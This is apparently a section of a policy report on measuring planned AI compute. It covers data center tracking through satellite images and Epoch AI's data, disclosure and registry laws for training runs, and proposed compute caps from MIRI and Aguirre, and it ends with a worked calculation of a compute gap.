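Compute grows faster than power because each new generation of chips does more with the same electricity. Developers haven't yet broken ground on most of the data centers they will open after 2029, so the table doesn't imply that construction stops then. For the same reason, Epoch AI can see only two to three years ahead, while some of the government projections in the Production Gap Report run to 2050.

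The near-term projections already look somewhat high. Globaia's chart projected that the 86 sites would reach 17.9 gigawatts by 1 December, but at the end of November Epoch AI put 99 sites at only 15.7 gigawatts. Part of the difference arises because Globaia's chart shows capacity rising steadily between dates, while a building actually opens all at once.

Counts that include plans at an earlier stage are far larger. In *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (2026), Martos counted 189 gigawatts of gas-fired power planned for data centers in the United States alone. That is about four times what Epoch AI's 86 sites would need in 2030, including cooling. Martos works for Global Energy Monitor, which supplied the data for the fossil fuel registry. In Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026), Martos called it "nearly impossible" to guess which proposals have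 a real chance.

The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centers, has estimated how much of the power planned for giant data centers will be used. Its *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) identified more than 350 projects of over 100 megawatts announced by January 2026. The institute expected developers to build half of them, and half of those to reach their planned capacity, so operators would use 25 percent of the planned power. This estimate seems to leave out power used by projects that open smaller than planned, so the share could be higher. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) reported another 84 proposals in the first half of 2026.

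A cautious count can also be too low. In February 2026, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reported that developers had 5 gigawatts under construction for that year, after opening nearly 6 in 2025. The 86 sites Epoch AI tracks alone added 5.7 gigawatts of IT power between January and September, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of site.

Epoch AI's rule on construction resembles Byrnes's preference for "developed" fossil fuel reserves. The rule excludes most speculative projects, but by the time a site appears in the database, local officials have usually approved it.

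### Announced progress in Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists compared a company's announcements with satellite images of its site. In October 2024, Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. Khazna said work had begun, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement confirms this.

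On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and large areas of bare ground. The steel appears to have been nearing completion only in August, when the eastern end of the main building still had none. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it is hard to think of a meaning that fits the images.

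The opening date also changed. Khazna first said the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, within 15 months, although most data centers take 18 to 30 months. By April 2025 it expected to finish the "initial project phase" in December 2026. A register of planned compute based on the original announcement would have had the opening date wrong by more than a year.

This is a single site, which the Federation of American Scientists chose partly because so many images of it were available. It shows that outsiders can catch a false or premature claim for very little money, but it doesn't show how common such claims are.

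### Stargate's plans and buildings

Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build data centers for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) compared the plans for its seven US sites with what images and other sources showed in April 2026:

| Site | Planned power (GW) | Expected completion | Progress in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Late 2026 | 0.3 GW operating |
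| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Late 2028 | Roof going on first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Late 2028 | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Late 2028 | Steel frame and roof on first building |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Late 2028 | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Late 2028 | Foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Unknown | Some land cleared |

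OpenAI and its partners were therefore running about 3 percent of the planned capacity. Abilene has since grown to about 1.2 gigawatts, if Epoch AI is right about the last two buildings. Shackelford still had no power online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*.

Companies don't always say whether an announced power capacity covers only the IT equipment or the whole facility. Vantage, which is building the Shackelford site, gives its capacity as 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, and Epoch AI estimates that the whole facility will need about 2 gigawatts. A register that added up announcements without checking which measure each one used could be wrong by more than 40 percent for a single site.

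OpenAI also planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, but dropped the expansion in March 2026 and said it would put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site, so the total compute planned at Abilene stayed about the same. Trackers need to follow both sites and companies, or they will record a change of tenant as a cut in planned compute.

Building permits don't reliably show when a data center will come online. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, from a firm that sells data on energy projects, reported that the third and fourth buildings in Abilene were due to be finished by March 2026 under Crusoe's building permits, but still weren't online in June. Epoch AI had counted them as operating since 23 May, so the two trackers disagreed even though both were watching the site closely.

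New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline for the Doña Ana site in March 2026, and environmental groups are trying to slow the federal permits. Cleanview thinks this could delay the project by years. In November, Epoch AI still projected completion in 2028 and ranked it the third-largest planned site in its database, at 1,750 megawatts.

Epoch AI's own forecasts have tended to be early. At its launch in November 2025, it predicted when five sites would pass 1 gigawatt of total facility power. Multiplying its later IT power estimates by its usual ratios gives a rough check:

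| Site | Forecast date | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | Passed 1 GW by late March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Passed 1 GW by June 2026 |
| Microsoft Fayetteville (now Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026, borderline | About 0.8 GW in November 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | About 0.8 GW in November 2026 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | Passed 1 GW around November 2026 |

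Cleanview's separate analysis of satellite images also indicates that New Carlisle passed 1 gigawatt in March. Colossus 2 may have been on time, but the gap between the January and June estimates is too long to tell. The other four were late or haven't arrived, though Epoch AI's revision of Prometheus accounts for some of that shortfall. Delays of a few months matter little for estimating how much compute there will be in 2028, but they matter more for a legal limit that takes effect on a fixed date.

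### Nondisclosure agreements

Outsiders can find a site once the land has been cleared, but residents and campaigners who want to influence a project need to know about it earlier. In many places around the United States, local officials have signed nondisclosure agreements with developers that prevent them from telling the public. *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a project in Boyce, Louisiana, where a technology company negotiated with several state and local officials under such agreements. The project surprised residents, some of whom objected to the secrecy, and by July 2026 the site was under construction.

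According to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*, developers argue that secrecy helps them avoid breaking insider trading rules. News of a very large investment could move a listed company's share price, which is a reason to control when the news comes out. It is a weaker reason to keep a site secret after the company has told investors about its spending plans.

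Lawmakers from both parties have proposed banning nondisclosure agreements between data center developers and public bodies in more than a dozen states, but business groups oppose the bans. Only Delaware's bill had cleared a legislature by 21 August 2026 (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). In Pennsylvania, a state Senate committee approved Senator Pennycuick's ban around the start of October and sent it to the full Senate (NorthcentralPa.com staff, 2026, *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development*).

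A ban would let officials answer questions about a project before they approve it. It wouldn't require anyone to measure, compile or publish the figures, so people tracking projects would still have to find each one and ask about it.

### Disclosure laws

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced a US Senate bill that would require public reporting on data centers, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S.5054). According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), it would cover every data center that demands at least 25 megawatts of power, whether or not its owner uses it for AI. Owners of new sites would have to submit estimates of electricity use, water use and backup power at least 180 days before opening. Existing sites would report within 180 days of the law's enactment and every year afterward, and the Department of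 Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the annual figures on their websites.

The bill would also override any nondisclosure agreement that prevented reporting. Penalties would be up to $50,000 a day for negligent failures to report and up to $100,000 a day for deliberate ones. But the draft doesn't say which federal agency would collect them, and it lets each state choose whether to enforce the rules itself.

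For anyone tracking compute, the bill would mainly improve accuracy. Operators would have to report their electricity use and power usage effectiveness, which together show how much power goes to the computers, so Epoch AI would rely much less on counting fans. The bill would also reveal many sites that are too small for Epoch AI's database. But it wouldn't require operators to report the number or type of chips, so the conversion to H100-equivalents would remain a guess at many sites.

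A report due six months before opening also wouldn't let the public see much further ahead than satellite images do. Abilene's first building took 16 months from land clearing to operation and was visible to satellites throughout, so a report on it would have arrived about 10 months after the first images.

King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the session, but expected the issue to return in 2027. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and Warner will have to introduce it again.

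The European Union already has a reporting requirement with a much lower threshold. Under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 follow-up regulation, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must submit yearly figures to an EU database, including installed IT power, energy and water use, and waste heat. The European Commission publishes totals for each country and for the EU, but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The reports cover the previous year's operation, so they don't include planned data centers.

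## Who has to disclose a planned training run?

None of the main AI laws makes a company tell the public about a training run before it starts. The European Union comes closest, because developers must privately notify the European Commission once they know that a run will pass a certain amount of compute. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader duty to report every three months on runs planned for the next six months, but it never finalized the rule. Most other laws and proposals apply when a model is ready for release, after the training run has ended.

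### A run from the outside

Satellites can follow the construction of a data center for more than a year. A training run happens inside a finished building, which looks the same from above whether its chips are training a model or answering users' questions. The electricity supplier might notice a difference. While Meta was training the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, thousands of chips sometimes paused or restarted together, which changed the data center's power use by tens of megawatts. But suppliers don't publish such detailed readings for a single customer.

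A run is also less definite than a building. A company can split it across several sites, stop it early or restart it with different settings. After the first long run, called pre-training, developers train the model further on feedback and practice problems, which can also use a lot of compute. Outsiders normally hear about all this when the company announces a finished model. They may never hear about a model that the company abandons or keeps for its own use.

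If the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, outsiders can estimate the compute quite well afterwards. Developers count data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

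Meta published the same figure. Without the model's size and the amount of training data, an estimate has to start from the hardware and is much rougher. Suppose outsiders know that a company used 50,000 H100-equivalents, but only that the run lasted between 60 and 120 days and that the chips sustained between 30 and 50 percent of their theoretical peak speed. The run could have used between 0.8 × 10²⁶ and 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Several laws and bills have a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and an outsider couldn't tell whether this run exceeded it.

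The leading American companies have mostly stopped publishing how much compute they use for training. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware and training compute out of its GPT-4 technical report in March 2023, citing competition and safety, and its main rivals have generally done the same since. Companies that let people download their models, including several Chinese companies, more often publish enough information for others to calculate the training compute. Outsiders usually have to estimate it for the most capable models.

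### What the law requires now

| Law | Trigger | Timing | Who receives the information | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of knowing that the model will cross it | European Commission | A list of models, without trade secrets |
| California's SB 53 | Model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Mostly at release | The public, and the state for some reports | Safety framework and a report on each model |
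| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Ongoing, with incident reports within 72 hours | The public and the state | Safety framework |
| China's algorithm registry | Services that generate content or could sway public opinion | Within 10 days of publication | The internet regulator | Basic details of registered services |

Of these, only the EU duty can apply to a specific run before it ends. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Developers can know this before training ends because they allocate compute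 to large runs in advance, according to the recital reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The advance trigger matters because a large run crosses 10²⁵ FLOP early. The same 50,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40 percent of their theoretical peak speed, would get there in about six days. If the two-week deadline started only then, the Commission might not hear about a 90-day run until day 20. The notice has to include the estimated compute and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*. For the runs it covers, the Commission should therefore be receiving the number needed to count planned compute.

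But the duty has gaps. Article 52 doesn't define how firm a plan must be before a company "knows" that it will cross the threshold, and it sets no minimum notice period. A company could approve a run, start it the next day and still meet the two-week deadline by giving notice after training had begun. The duty also covers only models that the developer will place on the EU market, which includes some that it uses internally to provide a service. A Chinese company that sells only in China doesn't have to give notice.

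Further training is another gap. PPC Land reports that the Commission's guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer apparently doesn't have to give new notice of a very large additional run on a model the Commission already knows about. A different company that does the additional training takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. That company could add 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the notification threshold, to a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP without taking on those duties.

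The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand technical documentation, which must include the computing resources and energy used in training. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

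Hardly any of this reaches the public. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 sets no deadline for the list and protects trade secrets. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but not of their compute. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in the first week of enforcement that about a third of the summaries it expected didn't exist.

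The Commission can also designate a model that stays below 10²⁵ FLOP if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. This will matter more as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. But in February 2026 the Commission made the detailed criteria for designation a low priority, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

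California's SB 53 doesn't require companies to announce a training run. Some of its duties can begin before a model is released, because the law covers companies that have started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations as well as those that have finished. Alston & Bird, a law firm, describes the main documents as a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model's intended uses, languages and outside evaluations. Neither has to include training compute. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which could include models the public hasn't heard of. The law exempts those summaries from public records requests.

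New York has opened registration for developers under the RAISE Act, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported. The state will learn from registration which companies are large enough to carry out such runs, but not when they plan to.

China's registry has a different purpose, which *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes as mainly managing AI's effect on public opinion and preventing social disruption. As of 2024, companies had to submit their name, the service's field of use and a self-assessment within 10 days of publication. The requirement to file depends on what the service does and whom it could influence, so a company could complete an enormous training run without filing anything if it didn't offer the model to the public.

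### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies on their ongoing and planned training of powerful models, and from owners of large computing clusters on where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. The department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. By September it had the first answers from major developers and compute providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

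That month the department proposed to make the reporting regular. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a US company would send a notice every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. The notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover runs planned to start by 15 October, so a run planned for 20 October would first appear in July. The department would usually have known about a run three to six months ahead, if the company had settled its plans by then. If a company decided on a run in late July and started it in September, the department might not have heard until October.

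Companies would also have reported any plan to acquire a cluster with a theoretical speed of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and very fast connections between its machines. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, such a cluster could complete a reportable run in about 29 days, so the two thresholds are consistent. A single building at OpenAI's site in Abilene would probably have exceeded the hardware threshold.

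After each notice, the department would have sent the company questions about the run, the results of safety tests and the security of the model's weights (the numbers anyone would need to copy the model). The company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would still have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row, which would have made it harder to stop reporting unnoticed.

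The burden was small. The department thought no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and estimated 5,000 hours of work a year for all of them. With 15 companies, that comes to about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that wrote the proposal, announced that the information would help ensure that models were safe, reliable and hard to misuse. The purpose was not to limit AI, and the bureau also wrote in the proposal that the government could use the reports to decide whether it needed to "stimulate development" of such models for national defense. A government can use a count of planned training runs to encourage more of them as well as to limit them.

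The department never published a final rule, so nobody has to file the reports. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which stopped the work on proposed rules and ended the duty to submit safety test results, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. Trump also froze all unfinished regulations until his administration had reviewed them. Robusto, in *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, predicted that the rule was unlikely to survive in its existing form. The proposal may never have been formally withdrawn. In April 2026 the legislation tracker AGORA still listed it as proposed on its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) page, although the page's copy of the text was from November 2024.

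The reporting requirement had a weak legal basis. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries that matter for defense. Some Republicans in Congress objected that AI reporting stretched the law too far. Congress could have avoided that dispute by writing the requirement into a statute, which a new president couldn't have revoked on his first day.

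The proposal also depended on companies to report themselves. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the US think tank IAPS, recommended also creating a voluntary channel for individual employees and third parties to report. This would have been especially useful for planned runs, because there may be no evidence of a run outside the company before it starts.

### Registries of models

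Proposals for registries began before the Commerce rule and have continued since. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that each country require developers to register models even slightly more capable than GPT-4. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, data and known capabilities. It would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration, and the government wouldn't have to find every offender itself.

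Hadfield and Cuéllar, a former judge who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, compared this registration with that of corporations, securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. They and O'Reilly, a technology publisher, also expected registration to reveal who was trying to avoid it, because most honest companies would comply and the authorities could look more closely at the rest. That argument seems weaker for secret training runs than for models on sale, because the authorities would be less likely to notice a company that neither registers nor sells its model.

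McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, worked out the idea in much more detail a year later. A developer would register before deployment and confirm or update the entry twice a year. An entry would include the number of parameters, the training compute, the amount and sources of data, the general type of hardware, security standards and test results. Companies that didn't comply would pay a percentage of their annual turnover. The registry would not set safety standards or issue licences, because McKernon and colleagues thought the methods for judging safety were still too immature.

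Both registries would give a government much more information than it has now, but only about models that already exist. Lawmakers could, in principle, move the registration deadline from deployment to the start of training. McKernon and colleagues chose deployment partly to keep the burden on developers low. Much of what they wanted in an entry, such as test results, also isn't available before training. An entry for a planned run could include only the developer, the dates, the hardware and the expected compute.

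Members of Congress introduced two relevant bills in 2026. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), a bipartisan bill from March, would make companies publish information about large models, including the computing power used to train and run them. It would cover models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, have over 10 million monthly users, or pose significant risks. Fully open-source models would be exempt. The law firm Alston & Bird considers the bill unlikely to pass unchanged. If it did pass, outsiders could replace many of their estimates with real figures, but only for models that are already available.

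Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act (S.5061), from July, would create a public registry of frontier models at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to King & Spalding, developers would have to register a model before releasing it and give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days ahead. The agency could advise developers but couldn't block the model. Developers who failed to provide access would owe at least $100,000 a day. A White House order from June 2026 already invites companies to submit models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release, but they can decline.

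Warner's bill defines a frontier model by what it can do and has no compute threshold. This avoids a number that will go out of date, but it makes the definition nearly useless for planned runs, because nobody can test a model before training it. A company does know roughly how much compute it has set aside, so a duty to report in advance more or less has to be based on compute, even though compute is an imperfect guide to danger.

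Both bills, like Warner's data center bill, will lapse in January 2027 unless they pass first. Neither would bring back the six-month outlook that the Commerce Department wanted.

### Confidential reports or published ones?

Most proposals would keep the important details confidential. McKernon and colleagues would let the public check only whether a particular model was registered. They argue that competitors could exploit details such as a model's design and training compute, and that test results might show criminals how to misuse the model. They also worry that publishing this information could encourage developers to race and neglect safety.

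These concerns apply more to some items in a report than to others. A good description of a training method could save a rival months of work, and a list of people with access to the weights would help a thief. The amount of compute reveals much less. Meta published its figure for Llama 3.1 voluntarily, although a company that gives its model away has less to protect than one that sells access. McKernon and colleagues also list data center locations as possibly hazardous, but Epoch AI already publishes the locations of many of the largest ones.

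For a planned run, the start date is probably more sensitive than the amount of compute. If a rival knew when a competitor would begin its largest run so far, it could guess when the competitor's next model would arrive and bring forward its own release. It could also conclude that it had more time than it thought and slow down. Whether publication would speed up or slow down a race depends on what companies now believe about each other, and there is little evidence either way.

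McKernon and colleagues also mention practical advantages of a private registry. It would be quicker to set up, face less resistance from AI companies and attract less public scrutiny. Speed and weaker resistance are good reasons for a government that needs to pass a law soon to choose a private registry. Less scrutiny would be convenient for officials, but the public would lose oversight.

Hadfield and colleagues argue that it isn't democratically legitimate for companies alone to know how they build such consequential technology. Their registry would give some civil servants that knowledge, but voters would have to trust that these officials were using it. For example, the Defense Production Act prohibits publishing answers to the Commerce Department's survey unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defense. When Trump revoked the order, outsiders couldn't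 judge what the government had learned from the reports or how much it would lose without them.

Publication also affects companies directly. In the US greenhouse gas programme, factories and power plants cut their emissions after the figures became public, apparently because managers could compare their sites with others and feared new laws. A confidential report doesn't allow that comparison. But a regulator can demand records, inspect a site and fine a company for a false report, which readers of a website can't do. Companies may also tell a regulator more if they know it won't publish everything.

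Many registers therefore publish some information and keep the rest confidential. Under the EU's chemicals law, the public can see how the authorities classify a substance, but its full composition and manufacturing process stay confidential. A register of training runs could similarly publish the developer's name and the approximate compute, and keep the methods, security measures and test details private.

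Publishing only a combined total would not fully hide each company's plans, because there are so few companies. Suppose three companies plan runs that add up to 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A company that plans 4 × 10²⁷ itself can subtract that from the total and learn that its two rivals plan 5 × 10²⁷ between them. If one rival then announces its plans, the first company can work out the other's. Publishing broad size bands would reveal less, for example only whether a run is above 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

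The European Commission has to publish a list of models, and it could add a size band to each entry using information it should already have. Developers might claim that even the band is a trade secret. Waiting until a model's release to publish the band would answer most commercial objections, but by then the developer would have used the compute, and it would be too late to ask it to change the plan.

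## What limit could planned AI compute be measured against?

Governments have agreed on temperature goals but not on a limit for compute. Researchers and campaigners have proposed limits, but the two most detailed proposals differ by a factor of 1,000. Anyone calculating a compute gap has to choose a proposed limit first, and that choice largely determines the result. A 2026 bill in the US Congress would instead ban superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at mental tasks) based on what it can do, regardless of how much compute its developer used.

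### Thresholds in existing law

The compute thresholds in current laws impose duties on developers but don't limit how much compute they may use. A developer that passes 10²⁵ FLOP has to notify the European Commission, and one that passes 10²⁶ in California has to publish safety documents. Both may then train a model with a thousand times as much compute.

The EU chose its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that match the most advanced ones, not models that are too dangerous to build. Measuring a compute gap against that threshold would mean treating a reporting rule as a ban, and no legislature has passed such a ban.

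S. 2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would require a federal testing programme to draft options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalization. The government would send Congress a detailed recommendation within 360 days, and Congress would then have to decide whether to set a limit.

### A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

The stricter of the two detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would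 need neither.

The limit has to be global to work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The UK government made a similar argument about oil, saying that other countries would replace whatever the UK didn't produce.

MIRI's later *Summary* of the agreement has the same thresholds and a separate ban on post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. Without this lower limit, a company could take a powerful model from before the agreement and add almost 10²⁴ FLOP of training to it.

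The agreement would also require owners of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to move it into a facility that inspectors can monitor, which is much stricter than registration. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university lab has, so the rule would affect almost no households. A companion version of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by two of MIRI's leaders. It notes that 16 is twice the number the book called clearly safe.

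MIRI would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but it proposes limiting compute instead because testing a finished model may come too late. It acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or even an AI that could do AI research by itself.

MIRI therefore set the cap well below the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, which it didn't consider dangerous in this sense. Two somewhat less advanced models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A training run at the cap would have cost about a million dollars. MIRI also assumed that the agreement would take one to two years to come into force, and that developers would get more out of the same compute by then.

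A higher cap would be easier to police, because 100,000 chips are much more noticeable than 1,000. MIRI gave ease of policing less weight. It calculated that someone with 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors might notice a run that long. But the same 16 chips would take only about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin. MIRI concedes that clusters of that size probably can't be monitored reliably.

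MIRI defends such a low cap by comparing AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The comparison works for people who already believe in the danger, but someone who doubts that present methods lead to superintelligence would see only the drawbacks of a cap, which MIRI admits are large if the threshold is too low. About 30 models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, ten times the proposed cap. Governments would have to agree on the danger before they could agree on the number, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist yet.

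They suggest reaching the agreement in stages, with the United States and China first notifying each other of major training runs and later negotiating limits. In climate policy, the limit came first, as a temperature goal set in 2015, and the production gap was first estimated in 2019.

The full agreement would produce very good data on planned runs, because developers would have to report every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it started, along with its training code and expected compute. But the public might not see any of this data, because under the companion draft on the If Anyone Builds It site, the international agency would keep declared runs confidential unless it found a violation.

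Andrea Miotti and a co-author proposed a cap before MIRI's draft, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The treaty's main provision would ban AI systems above a compute threshold.

### Aguirre's caps on training and use

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much higher cap in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Its chapter "How to not build AGI" would set a hard limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind any AI output. It would also limit an AI system to 10²⁰ FLOP per second while people use it, about the speed of 100,000 H100s.

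When Aguirre wrote the essay, 10²⁷ FLOP was more than any developer had used to train a model, so the cap would have left every existing model legal. The cap was meant to prevent runaway development of superintelligence. Aguirre calls compute a "very imperfect" stand-in for capability and risk, but argues that regulators can measure and verify it. Unless the cap is quite low, he doesn't expect it to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society.

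For that reason, he combines the caps with safety licences and strict legal liability. The strictest rules would apply to systems that are highly capable, work autonomously and can do many kinds of task. Chips could help enforce the caps, because manufacturers can build them to stop after a licensed amount of computation until they receive new permission.

MIRI and Aguirre set such different caps mainly because MIRI wants to keep AI development below its present level, potentially for decades, while Aguirre would let it continue up to a backstop and manage the risks below that with other rules.

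Their rules for counting compute also differ. Under the accounting rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a model's total includes the compute used to prepare its data and to train any larger model whose outputs it learned from. The companion to MIRI's draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, which seems to leave out the compute that another model used to write the training data. A developer could therefore get two quite different totals for the same model.

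### A ban on listed traits

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, whose official summary contains no compute figure. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

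The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity to deceive humans, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modify its own functions.

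Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and that the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

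If a developer finds a way to build the same dangerous system with a tenth of the compute, a ban based on a list of traits still applies, while a compute cap might not. But like Senator Warner's definition of a frontier model, a list of traits gives no amount of compute to compare with a planned data center or training run.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. It opposes the bill, but its evidence is the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers. If Reason is right, the limit on new compute for such models is zero, and every planned run would exceed it. If it's wrong, officials would have to decide what counts as "greatly" accelerating research, then predict whether a model that doesn't exist yet would do it.

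### A worked compute gap

Only the two proposals with numbers allow a calculation. Suppose that a company plans to use one million H100-equivalents for a 90-day training run. This is a realistic amount of hardware, since Colossus 2 in Memphis already has more. Assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers and sustain 40 percent of their theoretical speed:

1,000,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

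Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the whole run would use:

7.9 × 10²⁰ × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

| Compute | What happens there | Time for the run to reach it | Whole run as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring begins (MIRI's proposal) | 13 seconds | 600,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban (MIRI's proposal) | 21 minutes | 6,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification (EU law) | 3.5 hours | 600 |
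| 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety documents (California law) | 35 hours | 60 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban (Aguirre's proposal) | 15 days | 6 |

An H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, so a 16-bit run would take 42 minutes to reach MIRI's cap and would end at about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The companion draft counts operations in the format the developer used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so every operation in an 8-bit run counts in full.

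The planned run is about 500 percent above Aguirre's cap and 600,000 percent above MIRI's, in the percentage terms the Production Gap Report uses. The first figure happens to be close to the report's 500 percent for coal, but the two gaps have little else in common.

### Why this gap says less

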